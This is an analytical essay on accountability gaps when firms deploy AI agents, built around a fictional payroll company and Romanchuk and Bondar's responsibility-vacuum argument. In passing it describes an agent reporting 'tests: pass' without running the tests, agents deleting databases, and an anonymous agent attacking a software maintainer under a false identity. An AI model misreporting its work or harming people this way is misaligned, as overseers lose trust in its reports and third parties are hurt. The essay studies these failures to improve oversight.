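# Accountability gaps in AI deployment: system architecture, design goals and organisational incentives

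## What an accountability gap is and the four explanations of it

An accountability gap is a harmful outcome for which no court, regulator, employer or other overseer can make a suitable person or organisation explain what happened, submit to judgement and bear consequences. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the term for cases in which a company or public agency has handed part of a decision to software. For example, a lender's model may turn down an applicant, a car may steer itself, or an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) may rewrite payroll code. People built the system, chose to use it and often approved the result, but after the harm it may turn out that none of them had both authority over the decision and an understanding of it.

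Concern about accountability gaps predates AI. Dennis Thompson (1980) pointed out that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to assign moral responsibility to any of them, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that reliance on computers was eroding accountability. Writers now disagree about the cause. Some look for a defect in one part of the system. Others blame the way the parts fit together, the aims of the people who ordered the system, or incentives that reward leaving responsibility unassigned. Each explanation implies a different remedy, and a firm that picks the wrong one can spend a lot of money and still have nobody to answer for the next failure.

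### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Much of the AI literature takes its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union. Bovens describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a professional tribunal. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

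Some scholars had thought reporting and debate were enough for accountability, but Bovens argues that the actor must also face possible consequences, because otherwise it is only supplying information. The consequences don't have to be imposed, so a regulator that hears a good explanation and closes the file has still held the company to account. They also don't have to be fines. A minister may have to resign, and an ombudsman with no power to punish can expose an agency's conduct and leave parliament to act on it. A company that published every log of its AI system, addressed to nobody in particular, would be transparent but not accountable, because it would not have answered to anyone.

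*The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) identifies two ways a gap can open in an accountability relation. The parties may disagree about who owes an account to whom and by what standard, or they may agree on these terms but the party who owes the account persistently fails to give one.

Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame or praise. By the usual test, given in Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017), a person is responsible if her act or omission helped to cause the outcome and she acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Careless or deliberate ignorance does not excuse her. Legal liability is a duty, enforceable by a court, to pay compensation or take a penalty. A court is one kind of forum, so liability is one kind of consequence that a forum can impose.

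Someone can be accountable for something without being responsible for it. A dog owner, for example, may have to answer for a bite that she did nothing to cause. Nissenbaum, as Lechterman reports her, holds that people can likewise be accountable for what a subordinate or a machine did. Other philosophers, including Gary Watson, treat responsibility as a precondition of accountability. On Watson's usage, a proof that nobody is morally responsible for an AI system's act would also show that nobody is accountable for it. On Nissenbaum's usage, a forum could still call on the maker or the owner to answer for the act. Bovens's relation contains no condition of fault, so it fits Nissenbaum's usage better.

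### Four situations that go by the same name

The best-known argument in this debate concerns cases where nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) assumes that people can justly bear responsibility only for what they knew about and controlled. The manual for an ordinary machine describes how it will behave. The operator accepts responsibility by switching it on, and the manufacturer is responsible only if the machine departs from the specification. This division fails when a machine keeps learning after delivery, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and the delay costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the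 lift had changed its own parameters since installation.

Matthias weakens this argument by also saying that a system which learns by trial and error will unavoidably make errors. Its maker then knows before the sale that errors of this general sort are coming. That is enough for Thompson, who requires an executive to have foreseen only that mistakes of the kind were probable, not the particular act. Matthias concedes part of the point in a footnote, where he allows that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. Other replies propose a different kind of responsibility to fill the gap. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) lists Tigard, who proposes a forward-looking duty to correct, and Goetze, who proposes a vicarious responsibility based on moral entanglement.

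The problem of many hands can arise without a learning machine. Each contributor may well meet the conditions for a share of the responsibility, but the shares do not add up to the harm. Thompson uses the example of the Gulf oil spill. Crews and managers on the rig made mistakes, executives neglected duties, and regulators could have demanded more spending on safety, but even if we blame each of them in proportion, the damage exceeds the total blame. Organisations also encourage the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Thompson rejects it because if it clears one person, it clears everyone in turn. Bovens adds that the passage of time contributes to the problem, because committee members leave before their ideas take effect and an agency ends up acting on "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions."

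In other cases a forum blames the wrong person. Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot needed those sensors and disconnected, the pilots misread the situation and stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators named several causes, including the cockpit's feedback to the crew. American news reports opened with the pilots' role, and one mentioned only far down that Airbus knew about icing in these sensors and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish attributes part of this pattern to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilot can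 officially fail. She uses the concept to describe who takes the blame when accountability gaps arise, not to explain why they arise.

The last explanation is that everyone knows who caused the harm, but those people face no consequences. Nissenbaum called one form of this ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes how the software industry has used terms of service, which customers accept with a click, to deny responsibility for its products. A forum can also choose not to judge individuals, as the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. Thompson cites a co-chair's later remark that a list of bad actors would have wrecked the commission. Matthias himself seems to have moved towards this kind of explanation, which concerns power and has little to do with learning machines. He told The Irish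 Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

Measured against Bovens's relation, these situations are gaps to different degrees. Where Matthias's conditions fail, or where there are too many hands, a forum can often treat the organisation as the actor instead of looking for individuals. Bovens notes that most Western countries accept corporate liability in civil, administrative and even criminal law. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) grants that this is often necessary, since organisations decide whether to deploy a system and what evidence to keep, but argues that accountability has to be established in the deployment before the system acts, or it will be mainly a "postmortem fact." A firm that pays a fine but cannot explain the decision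 has faced consequences without giving an account. Where liability is disclaimed, the actor can give a full and honest account and still face no consequences. A moral crumple zone formally satisfies the whole relation, and counts as a gap only because the person who answers is not a suitable one.

A simpler obstacle to accountability is that anyone can run an AI agent over the internet without being identified. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the case of an AI that does harm and has no identifiable human owner. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar case, in which an agent built on the open-source system OpenClaw attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and its operator could not be identified. The operator may have had plenty of knowledge and control, but the forum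 cannot call someone to account without knowing who they are.

### A firm to test the explanations on

Larkfield is an invented company that sells payroll software. AI agents write the changes to its code. Automated tests check each change against conditions that Larkfield's engineers specified in advance, and a named employee, the approver, has to approve every change before it goes live. Larkfield records each approval under her name. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes this workflow as a common one in software development. The tests can show that the program still runs and that the specified cases come out right, but not that the engineers specified the right cases.

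One day an agent changes the overtime calculation. The tests pass, the approver accepts the change, and the night staff of several customers are underpaid. Any of the situations above could follow from this incident. Perhaps nobody could have predicted what the agent would write. Perhaps a product manager requested the change vaguely, one engineer configured the agents, another wrote inadequate tests, and the approver trusted them all. Larkfield might dismiss the approver and tell its customers that human error was the cause. Or it might admit everything and cite the contract clause that excludes compensation.

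### Four explanations

A coding error can explain why the wages were wrong, but not why nobody at Larkfield can answer for them. The four explanations give competing reasons for this lack of accountability.

A component fault is a defect in one part, such as a coding error, a bad model or a negligent reviewer. Most engineers would look for one first, and finding a clear one often makes accountability easier. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. The inquiries found a software error, the manufacturer faced numerous lawsuits, and Elish cites the case as one where no moral crumple zone formed. Nissenbaum read the same accidents differently, as a case of many hands that hid the part key individuals had played. A component fault can produce a gap when the defect is in a part meant to keep someone answerable. For example, Larkfield's approver may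 have had ample time but not bothered to read the change, or the record of who requested it may have been lost. Nissenbaum's barrier of "bugs" describes another route to a gap, in which developers dismiss errors as something all software has.

Architecture means how the models, tools, checks and human roles connect, and who must approve what. On this explanation, the gap can appear at Larkfield even when every part does its job. Romanchuk and Bondar call a decision a responsibility vacuum when nobody has both authority over it and the capacity to understand it, and they distinguish this from technical defects, process failures and human error. Nguyen and colleagues make the stronger claim that some configurations of actors, systems and institutions constitute the absence of accountability rather than cause it, and that no amount of effort helps while the configuration lasts. This protects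 the claim from many counterexamples, but it leaves unexplained why Larkfield has that configuration. Even when the cause is architectural, Thompson holds that officials are rightly responsible for what follows if they had the authority and knowledge to change a bad structure and left it alone. He admits that the search for past designers runs into the problem of many hands again, and he would designate someone beforehand to oversee the structure.

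A design goal is an outcome that the system's designers or buyers set out to achieve. Larkfield had two: throughput, meaning many changes in a given time, and a visible human approval on each change, which reassures customers and auditors. Romanchuk and Bondar say that companies adopt the workflow because "it preserves familiar governance structures while enabling higher development throughput." They mean this as background, but it seems to describe both goals. Matthias had noticed the tension between automation and human checking in 2004. Discussing a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available, he says that if every machine could have a human expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. The remedies that Romanchuk and Bondar propose reflect the same tension. A firm can give up speed by slowing its agents to a pace that people can follow. Or it can give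 up having one person answer for each change, either by making someone answer for whole batches of changes or for the system, or by letting the system deploy changes by itself and treating the results as the firm's own liability.

An organisational incentive is a reward or penalty that gives a firm, an agency or an employee a reason to make a choice, whatever the stated goal. Larkfield may sincerely want a responsible approver and still promote managers for speed. It may also find an unassigned responsibility convenient. Nguyen and colleagues draw on two ideas from earlier writers. An accountability sink is a system, such as a dense bureaucracy, whose structure absorbs blame so that nobody has to answer for what happens. Rationalised unaccountability is the habit of presenting AI as objective and free of human influence to escape consequences. Evidence of motive is harder to find than evidence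 of structure, and a firm that profits from a gap may not have created it for that reason.

| Explanation | Cause of the gap at Larkfield | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Component fault | The approver neglected a check she had time for, or a tool lost the record of the request | Retrain or replace the approver; repair the tool |
| Architecture | Every change needs one person's approval, and nobody owns the agents' output as a whole | Appoint an owner for batches of changes or for the whole system |
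| Design goals | Larkfield wanted many changes and a human name on each | Accept fewer changes, or stop promising individual approval |
| Organisational incentives | Speed pays, and an unanswered failure costs Larkfield little | Make such failures expensive, through contracts, fines or managers' pay |

More than one of these causes can operate in the same firm, but the explanations are still rivals because they predict different results from a partial repair. Suppose Larkfield replaces a careless approver with an excellent one. If the fault lay in that component, the approver, the gap will close and stay closed. If it lay in the architecture, the new approver will soon be signing changes she does not understand. Suppose Larkfield then redraws the approval rules but keeps both of its goals. Someone who blames the goals expects the new rules to produce another gap. Someone who blames incentives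 expects Larkfield to let even sound rules decay for as long as it earns more by leaving responsibility unsettled.

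## Whether "emergent" excludes predictable or intended

It is natural to call an accountability gap emergent if it comes from the way a firm connects its software and its staff. Philosophers use "emergent" in several senses, most of which do not imply that the gap was unpredictable or unwanted. Many people, however, take the word to imply both. On that reading, the architectural explanation would rule out explanations that appeal to design goals and incentives, and Larkfield's managers would have an excuse.

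### Weak and strong emergence

In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it from truths about the lower level, even in principle. It is weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected, given the principles that govern the lower level. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence. He argues that an ideal reasoner who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce everything else, including the facts of economics. That reasoner could presumably also deduce that nobody at Larkfield will be able to answer for a payroll error.

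Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, sets a stricter test. A state of the whole is weakly emergent if someone could derive it from outside conditions and the rules governing the parts, but only by simulation, running the rules forward step by step. His simplest example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. One pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, spreads and throws off debris until it settles after 1,103 steps. The only known way to find this out is to run the game. The rules still fix every step, and Bedau says that anyone who has the rules and the outside conditions can in principle predict the result with complete certainty.

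Other writers tie weak emergence to surprise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it under the heading "Novelty as Unpredictability", and Chalmers defines it by what is unexpected. But he adds that emergence in this sense is a psychological property, which depends partly on how hard a given observer finds the deduction. A failure may therefore be emergent to a new manager even if it is obvious to an engineer. If the manager calls it emergent, we learn that he didn't expect it, but not what he could have found out by asking.

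Chalmers also considers a much looser definition, on which a property is emergent if the whole has it and none of the parts do. He rejects it as too broad because decks of cards would qualify. For questions of accountability, though, this definition is enough if we add that the property follows from the parts and their interaction, and the architectural explanation requires no stronger sense of emergence.

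One of Chalmers's proposals, in a 1990 note, is that emergence occurs when someone designs a system on certain principles and interesting properties arise that were not among the designer's goals. An intended gap could not be emergent in this sense. But anyone who calls the gap emergent in this sense must first establish what Larkfield's managers were aiming at, so they can't use the label as evidence that the managers weren't aiming at the gap.

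### A queue with nothing broken

Suppose Larkfield's help desk receives 50 queries a day and its staff can answer 40. After 20 working days, 200 queries are waiting. In general, if *a* queries arrive each day and the staff can answer *s*, with *a* greater than *s*, the backlog after *t* days is (*a* − *s*)*t*. The telephones work, and the staff are quick and competent. Falling ten queries further behind each day is a property of the desk as a whole, not of any individual clerk, and anyone with the two figures can calculate it in advance.

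Queues can also surprise people when capacity is sufficient on average. Suppose a single clerk takes calls that arrive at random and vary randomly in length. In the standard model, if the clerk is busy for a fraction *r* of the time, the average number of callers waiting is *r*²/(1 − *r*). That is about three callers at 80 per cent, eight at 90 per cent and eighteen at 95 per cent. A manager who cuts staff so that the clerk is busy 95 per cent of the time instead of 90 more than doubles the average queue, and she may be astonished by this even though it is a textbook result.

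Chalmers discusses a similar case from Douglas Hofstadter, in which an operating system overloads at around 35 users. The design doesn't specify the number 35, but the number follows from it, and Chalmers counts this as emergence. The help desk's backlog is not emergent by Bedau's strict test, because simple arithmetic can predict it without a simulation. The backlog is exactly predictable whether or not it is called emergent. If Larkfield loses money on every call, its managers may also welcome the backlog because it makes customers give up.

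### Accidents in safety engineering

Safety researchers have argued for decades about failures that arise from a system as a whole. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow identified two properties that make a technology dangerous. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in unplanned sequences that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that there is too little slack for anyone to intervene between one event and the next. Perrow argued that in a system with both, small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody anticipated, and operators won't be able to stop the effects from spreading. He called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

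His main example was the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the valve was shut, misjudged how much water was in the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

The valve at Three Mile Island did break, and Perrow's theory is about minor failures that interact. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, goes further in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), arguing that an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that sensors in the legs gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, the software registered a landing, and the engines shut down about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew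 that the sensors produced such signals, and the software met its written requirements. The claim that a responsibility vacuum needs no malfunction is an argument of the same kind.

Leveson treats safety as a control problem. People at each level, from the regulator down to the programmer, have to impose constraints, such as keeping the engines running until touchdown. An accident means that a constraint was missing or that nobody enforced it. This makes it easier to ask who should have imposed or enforced it. In the lander's case, whoever wrote the software requirements left out what other engineers knew about the legs.

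Perrow's theory has met several objections. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied American aircraft carriers, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents given how dangerous the work is. They credited training, redundancy and a practice of letting even the most junior sailor on deck halt flight operations. Scott Sagan replied in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) with a history of near misses involving American nuclear weapons, whose safety record had seemed excellent.

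Perrow predicts only that an accident will come eventually, so a good safety record can't refute him, which is itself an objection to his theory. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999) that Perrow's two properties are poorly defined and that the theory covers only a small class of accidents. Perrow accepted part of this criticism. He later wrote that Bhopal and other disasters of the 1980s were not system accidents, and blamed managers who had not tried very hard.

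Hopkins then questioned the leading case, Three Mile Island. In 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made a similar mistake about the cooling. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned his colleagues in a memo, but the company did not pass new instructions to the operators at Three Mile Island in time. This seems to be the most damaging objection to using Perrow to excuse a firm, because someone at the company had already described the interaction that baffled the operators.

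### Foreseeable, foreseen, intended and retained

People who say an outcome was "no accident" may mean any of four things. The table applies each meaning to Larkfield's inability to find anyone who can answer for the night staff's missing pay.

| Claim about the gap | What would make it true at Larkfield |
|---|---|
| Foreseeable | A competent manager could have predicted it from information she had or could easily have obtained |
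| Foreseen | A particular person did predict it, for example an engineer who warned that the approver no longer understood the changes |
| Intended | Someone aimed at it, as an end or as a means to something else, such as avoiding claims |
| Retained because it benefits someone | The gap persists because it saves somebody money or trouble, whatever its origin |

If someone foresaw an outcome, it was foreseeable, unless they made a lucky guess. If someone intended an outcome, they usually foresaw it as at least possible. But people can fail to foresee a foreseeable outcome, or foresee one they don't intend. Retention is a separate matter, because a gap can persist because of its benefits even if nobody planned or noticed it.

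A rough test of whether planners intended an outcome is whether they would have thought their plan had failed without it. If Larkfield's managers would have been delighted to find that one of their engineers could explain the overtime change, they did not intend the gap. But that doesn't clear them of blame. Negligence requires only that a reasonable person would have foreseen harm of the relevant kind, which is close to Thompson's standard for executives. The law also doesn't fully separate foresight from intention. Jeremy Bentham called consequences that a person foresees but doesn't want "obliquely intentional". Since *R v Woollin* (1998), an English jury in a murder trial may find intention where the defendant knew that death or serious injury was virtually certain.

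An emergent gap, in Bedau's sense or the looser one, may fit all four descriptions at once. For example, a manager who understood queues could deliberately create a backlog.

### From result to purpose

Some critics of organisations skip these distinctions and infer intention from results. They often cite the British management consultant Stafford Beer, whose maxim was that the purpose of a system is what it does. Beer used it in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) and argued that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do. By this reasoning, if Larkfield's approval process keeps producing errors that nobody can answer for, its purpose is to produce them.

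Beer himself seems to have meant something milder. In a passage quoted by Quality Digest, he writes that a good observer "will impute the purpose of the system from its actions". One of his examples was a car company that moved spare parts between garages so slowly that his car developed new faults while he waited. The company may have been trying to keep less money tied up in stock, but to Beer, as a customer, it was a system for not supplying spare parts. He took such examples to show that the observer supplies the purpose, so two observers can supply different ones. We therefore can't use the maxim in this form to infer what anyone at the company wanted.

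Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends a stronger version, in which an investigator starts by assuming that a system's outputs are exactly what it was designed to produce. This is useful for someone who trusts mission statements too readily. It may prompt her to ask who gains from the approval process at Larkfield, but she would still need evidence that the process exists because of that gain.

Scott Alexander attacked the maxim in a 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. By the same logic, he wrote, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, when in fact the doctors are trying to cure everybody and cancer is hard to cure. The purpose of New York's buses would likewise be to emit carbon dioxide, which is a side effect of moving people around.

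Many readers defended Beer, and Alexander answered them in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. Their most popular reading was that if a system consistently fails at its stated purpose and people don't change it, we should consider whether some hidden purpose matters more. Alexander agrees, but would also consider whether the problem is hard, special interests have distorted the system, or several causes are at work. A reader called Rob argued that anyone who continues a system with known outcomes tacitly accepts them. That seems right, but it shows only that people foresaw the outcomes and put up with them, as New York's transport officials did with the exhaust fumes.

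Alexander's best argument is that purposes help us predict behaviour even when people fail. Iran's intelligence agency has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out, but someone who assumes it is trying to will still correctly predict that its officers will question security staff and try to intercept messages. Similarly, if managers at Larkfield want an approver who can answer for the changes, we would expect them to react when she tells them she can't follow the code, perhaps by giving her fewer changes or more help. If they do nothing, and do nothing again after the next failure, the hypothesis that they sincerely want such an approver predicts their behaviour badly. Internal documents could test that hypothesis more directly.

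A gap can also serve a firm's interests without anyone having planned it. Social scientists use the term "functional explanation" for the claim that a practice exists or persists because of its beneficial effects. The philosopher Jon Elster objected in *Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory* (1982) that such accounts usually show only that somebody benefits. In biology, natural selection explains how a useful trait spreads. Elster demanded a comparable mechanism in social science, a feedback loop in which an unintended and unrecognised benefit to a group keeps the practice going through that group.

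Larkfield could have such a loop. Perhaps departments with vague responsibilities lose fewer disputes with customers and so report better results. Head office promotes their managers, who take their habits with them, and nobody connects the vagueness with the results. An investigator could check each link. If one is missing, for example because promotions don't depend on these results, the loop doesn't explain the gap, even though Larkfield profits from it. If managers understand the benefit and keep the gap because of it, no hidden loop is needed to explain the gap, but the investigator has to prove what they knew and wanted.

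The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Elster asked for too much. He pointed out that biologists before Darwin already had good reason to believe that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Evidence that a feature regularly appears where it would be useful can support a functional explanation before anyone knows the mechanism. This is a fair reply, but it requires evidence from many cases. Cohen's argument would have some force if many firms blurred their lines of responsibility soon after lawsuits became more expensive, but it gives little support to a functional explanation of a single firm like Larkfield.

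### "Emergent" as an excuse

Managers and engineers have an obvious reason to prefer an explanation in which nobody chose the failure. Blaming "bugs", one of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability, is one such explanation, but Cooper and colleagues point out that the errors considered inevitable change over time. Once a new debugging tool can catch a type of error, leaving it in becomes sloppy or negligent.

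Machine learning has also made it easier for developers to avoid blame, because errors are a normal part of any statistical method. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer classifier that was 94 per cent accurate in testing. Its makers can call any misdiagnosis one of the expected 6 per cent. If accuracy then drops in use, they can call the drop a bug, when the real cause may be negligence or a model that does not work well on new patients. Describing systems as autonomous and intelligent also encourages people to blame the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting.

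Kroll (2018) makes a similar complaint about the word "inscrutable" in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*. Even if nobody can say why an advertising system showed someone a particular advertisement, the company decided that the system was fit for use, and outsiders can demand its reasons. Kroll also regards the inability to explain the individual advertisement as a design choice. He says that calling a system's effects unforeseeable "pre-apologizes" for its failures. He admits that engineers can't be expected to have perfect foresight, but argues that medicine is uncertain too, and we still punish doctors who fall below a standard of care. He would call it malpractice for a company to deploy inadequate technology.

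Kroll is persuasive about the decision to deploy, but less so when he says that the presence of software defects is a choice. An industry could perhaps choose to spend far more on preventing defects, but a programmer working to a deadline can't make that choice for the industry. Calling a failure a choice doesn't establish who made it, which is where the problem of many hands arises.

The question is more urgent with AI agents that act directly on the world. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) points out that such agents already delete databases, advise patients and draft legal documents, and that people cannot simply take back a wrong output. It attributes the vacuum to deploying agents when law and regulation are not ready for them. If Larkfield gives an agent access to the payroll code before deciding who will answer for the results, the agent's autonomy explains little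 about the accountability gap, because Larkfield gave it that autonomy.

These criticisms apply to people who stop at the word "emergent". They don't refute a structural diagnosis, because someone who makes one can still name whoever chose the structure. At Larkfield, someone wrote the approval rule and a particular executive bought the agents. Cockburn (2026), in *Accountability Is A Design Property*, offers a practical way to look for such people. He separates the complexity of a difficult field, such as medicine, from the complexity that organisations create through ambiguous handoffs and undocumented connections between systems. He wants policy to require a map of responsibilities across suppliers, integrators and operators that matches who can actually change what. With such a map, an executive who could have changed the approval rule could not claim that nobody was responsible for the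 gap.

Some structures have no single designer. Larkfield may have added its tests, agents and approval rules over several years, under different managers, on top of a model that another company supplies and can alter. Thompson's point about officials who leave a bad structure alone is more useful here, because it focuses on who can change the structure now and what they have learned about it. Before the night staff were underpaid, Larkfield's directors might honestly have said that nobody had foreseen this kind of failure, but they can't say that about the next one.

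## The argument from decision volume and human review capacity

Romanchuk and Bondar give the most explicit account of how an accountability gap can open while every part of a system works. They argue that AI agents can produce decisions faster than people can understand them, while firms still require a person to approve each one, so that past a certain volume the approvers no longer understand what they approve. They published the argument in January 2026 as a preprint without data. They maintain that it follows from its assumptions and needs no empirical test, so the conclusion depends largely on whether those assumptions hold.

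### Authority, capacity and the vacuum

In their terms, a person has authority over a decision if she has the formal right to trigger it, her organisation recognises her as the one who decides, and the decision is irreversible or binds outsiders. She can have authority without understanding the decision. She has capacity if, in the time available, she can work out what went into the decision, what it changes and how it might plausibly fail, well enough to justify holding her responsible. Even a brilliant engineer lacks capacity if she has only forty seconds to read a change or has no access to the code.

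A responsibility vacuum exists for a decision *D* when

Occurred(*D*) ∧ ∀*E* ¬(Authority(*E*, *D*) ∧ Capacity(*E*, *D*)).

A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision took effect and no entity *E* had both authority over it and capacity for it. At Larkfield, the approver had authority over the overtime change. A payroll specialist in another team might have understood it, but she had no right to approve it. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju had already used the phrase "responsibility vacuum" in 2025 for fragmented responsibility in healthcare AI. Romanchuk and Bondar contributed the definition and the claim that volume produces the condition.

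A responsibility vacuum and an accountability gap can each occur without the other. Larkfield's directors could explain themselves to a court and pay compensation for a change that nobody had understood. Conversely, an approver might fully understand a change and still face no consequences because the customer's contract excludes them.

### Ten approvers and 600 changes

Romanchuk and Bondar compare two rates. Generation throughput, *G*, is the number of decisions needing approval in a given time. Verification capacity, *H*, is the number that people can meaningfully verify in the same time. *G* can grow as fast as a firm adds agents, while *H* grows at best in proportion to staff.

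Suppose Larkfield now has ten approvers, each with six hours a day for reviewing, which gives 3,600 minutes in total. If the agents produce 100 changes a day, each change can get 36 minutes of one approver's time. At 600 changes a day, each can get only 6 minutes. If understanding a change takes 30 minutes, *H* is 120 a day, and at 600 changes a day *G*/*H* is 5.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that review degrades once *G* exceeds *H* and stops working as a basis for decisions once *G* exceeds *τH*. The threshold *τ* varies with the difficulty of the decisions, the reviewers' expertise and their tools. Above the threshold, they expect ritual review, in which the approver still approves or rejects but her answer no longer depends on what she understands. Nobody could tell the difference from Larkfield's records, because the log has the same entry for an approver who read the code for half an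 hour and one who glanced at a green tick.

The derivation requires five conditions.

| Condition | At Larkfield | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can produce more decisions than any fixed staff can verify | Larkfield can start more agents whenever it likes | A cap on the agents' output |
| Approval requires a formal human action | Every change needs an approver's sign-off | Letting software approve some changes |
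| Nobody has the role of owning a batch of decisions | No employee owns the week's release as a whole | Appointing a release owner |
| The organisation's pressure favours throughput over depth of review | Managers complain about slow approvals and never about quick ones | Letting changes wait until someone has read them |
| The organisation attributes authority to individual decisions and not to batches or the system | The log names one approver for each change | Naming the release owner as the person who decides |

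Romanchuk and Bondar limit the argument to decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong. Their examples are merging code, deploying it and making payments.

### Why more tests might widen the gap

After a bad release, managers usually ask for more automated tests. Romanchuk and Bondar think this makes the vacuum worse. A passed test is a proxy signal, which an approver can use in place of examining the change. When she has six minutes, she looks at the test results because she can read them in seconds. Adding tests gives her more results to look at but no more time to examine the change.

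They also describe a slower effect. As a team gets used to deciding from test results, it stops routinely opening the code, which remains available, and *H* falls even though the firm has as many approvers as before. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) similarly claims that staff at financial firms become less able to check a highly autonomous system when it runs without substantive human review.

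This is plausible, but tests can also save an approver work. Suppose a new test recalculates 500 old payrolls after every change. She no longer has to check the arithmetic by hand and may understand a change in 20 minutes instead of 30, which would raise *H* from 120 to 180. Romanchuk and Bondar's conclusion holds only if tests replace reading more than they shorten it, which is a factual claim about how approvers behave that their argument can't establish.

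Their claim also concerns understanding, and they don't deny that tests catch errors. Better tests might cut faulty changes at Larkfield from twelve a day to three. Customers would be much better off, even if it became harder to find anyone who could answer for the remaining three.

### Coordinating work and verifying it

Firms often run their agents through an orchestrator, a program that assigns tasks and tracks their progress. Romanchuk and Bondar stress that orchestrators coordinate work without verifying it. In their example, the orchestrator counts a task as finished when the agent's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no subtasks remain open and the system has at least two confirmations. None of these conditions requires running the code. Another component then accepts the change if the agent's report contains the text "tests: pass", whether or not the agent ran the tests.

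An investigator at Larkfield would have trouble finding anyone to answer for the overtime change in such a system. The approver relied on the test results, the component that displayed them relied on the agent's report, and the orchestrator had established only that the agent had finished. Romanchuk and Bondar say that every component met its specification. That seems wrong about the component that displayed the results, since it accepted the agent's report unchecked. An engineer could repair this fault by running the tests independently. Their argument is stronger for a firm that has made this repair, because the tests then do pass and still nobody with authority has considered whether they cover night shifts.

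The false test report is an instance of semantic laundering, which Romanchuk and Bondar define in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) as a pattern in which a weakly supported claim gains the status of an observation by passing through a trusted interface, without any new evidence. For example, an agent may query a "risk expert" tool, which is another language model, about whether a change is safe. The tool returns "low risk". The software stores this output in the same way as a database result, and the agent uses it as a fact.

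They propose labelling tools by how each produces its output. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report the state of the world. Computations, such as sorting, transform existing observations. Generators, such as language models, produce new claims, which the system should never record as observations.

Romanchuk and Bondar also offer a theorem that circular justification is inevitable if a system treats the outputs of agents and tools as the same kind of claim, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets generated claims influence what it will assert. The result is not very surprising, since these assumptions already allow one model's unsupported claim to count as evidence for another's. They acknowledge that labelling the generators removes the problem, so the theorem identifies a flaw in a common design, not a limit on what agents can do.

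Their further claim that better models can't help is too strong. Suppose Larkfield tests a reviewing model on a thousand changes whose faults it already knows, and the model finds 90 per cent of them. Its verdict on a new change is then some evidence of whether that change is faulty. But that evidence is much weaker if the reviewing model tends to miss the errors that the writing model makes. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) raises this problem by asking what independent evidence remains when one model approves another's work.

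Romanchuk and Bondar regard laundering as one source of misleading proxy signals, but their argument from volume doesn't depend on it. Other researchers have taken up the idea of laundering. For example, *silence is endorsement* examines how a claim can lose its "unverified" label when one component passes it to another.

### What happens when approvers refuse to hurry

Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal of the responsibility vacuum argument, and several later authors have reached similar conclusions. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* argues that an extra AI decision may cost almost nothing, while holding someone to account for it requires attention to the particular case. However, a high volume of decisions does not by itself produce a responsibility vacuum.

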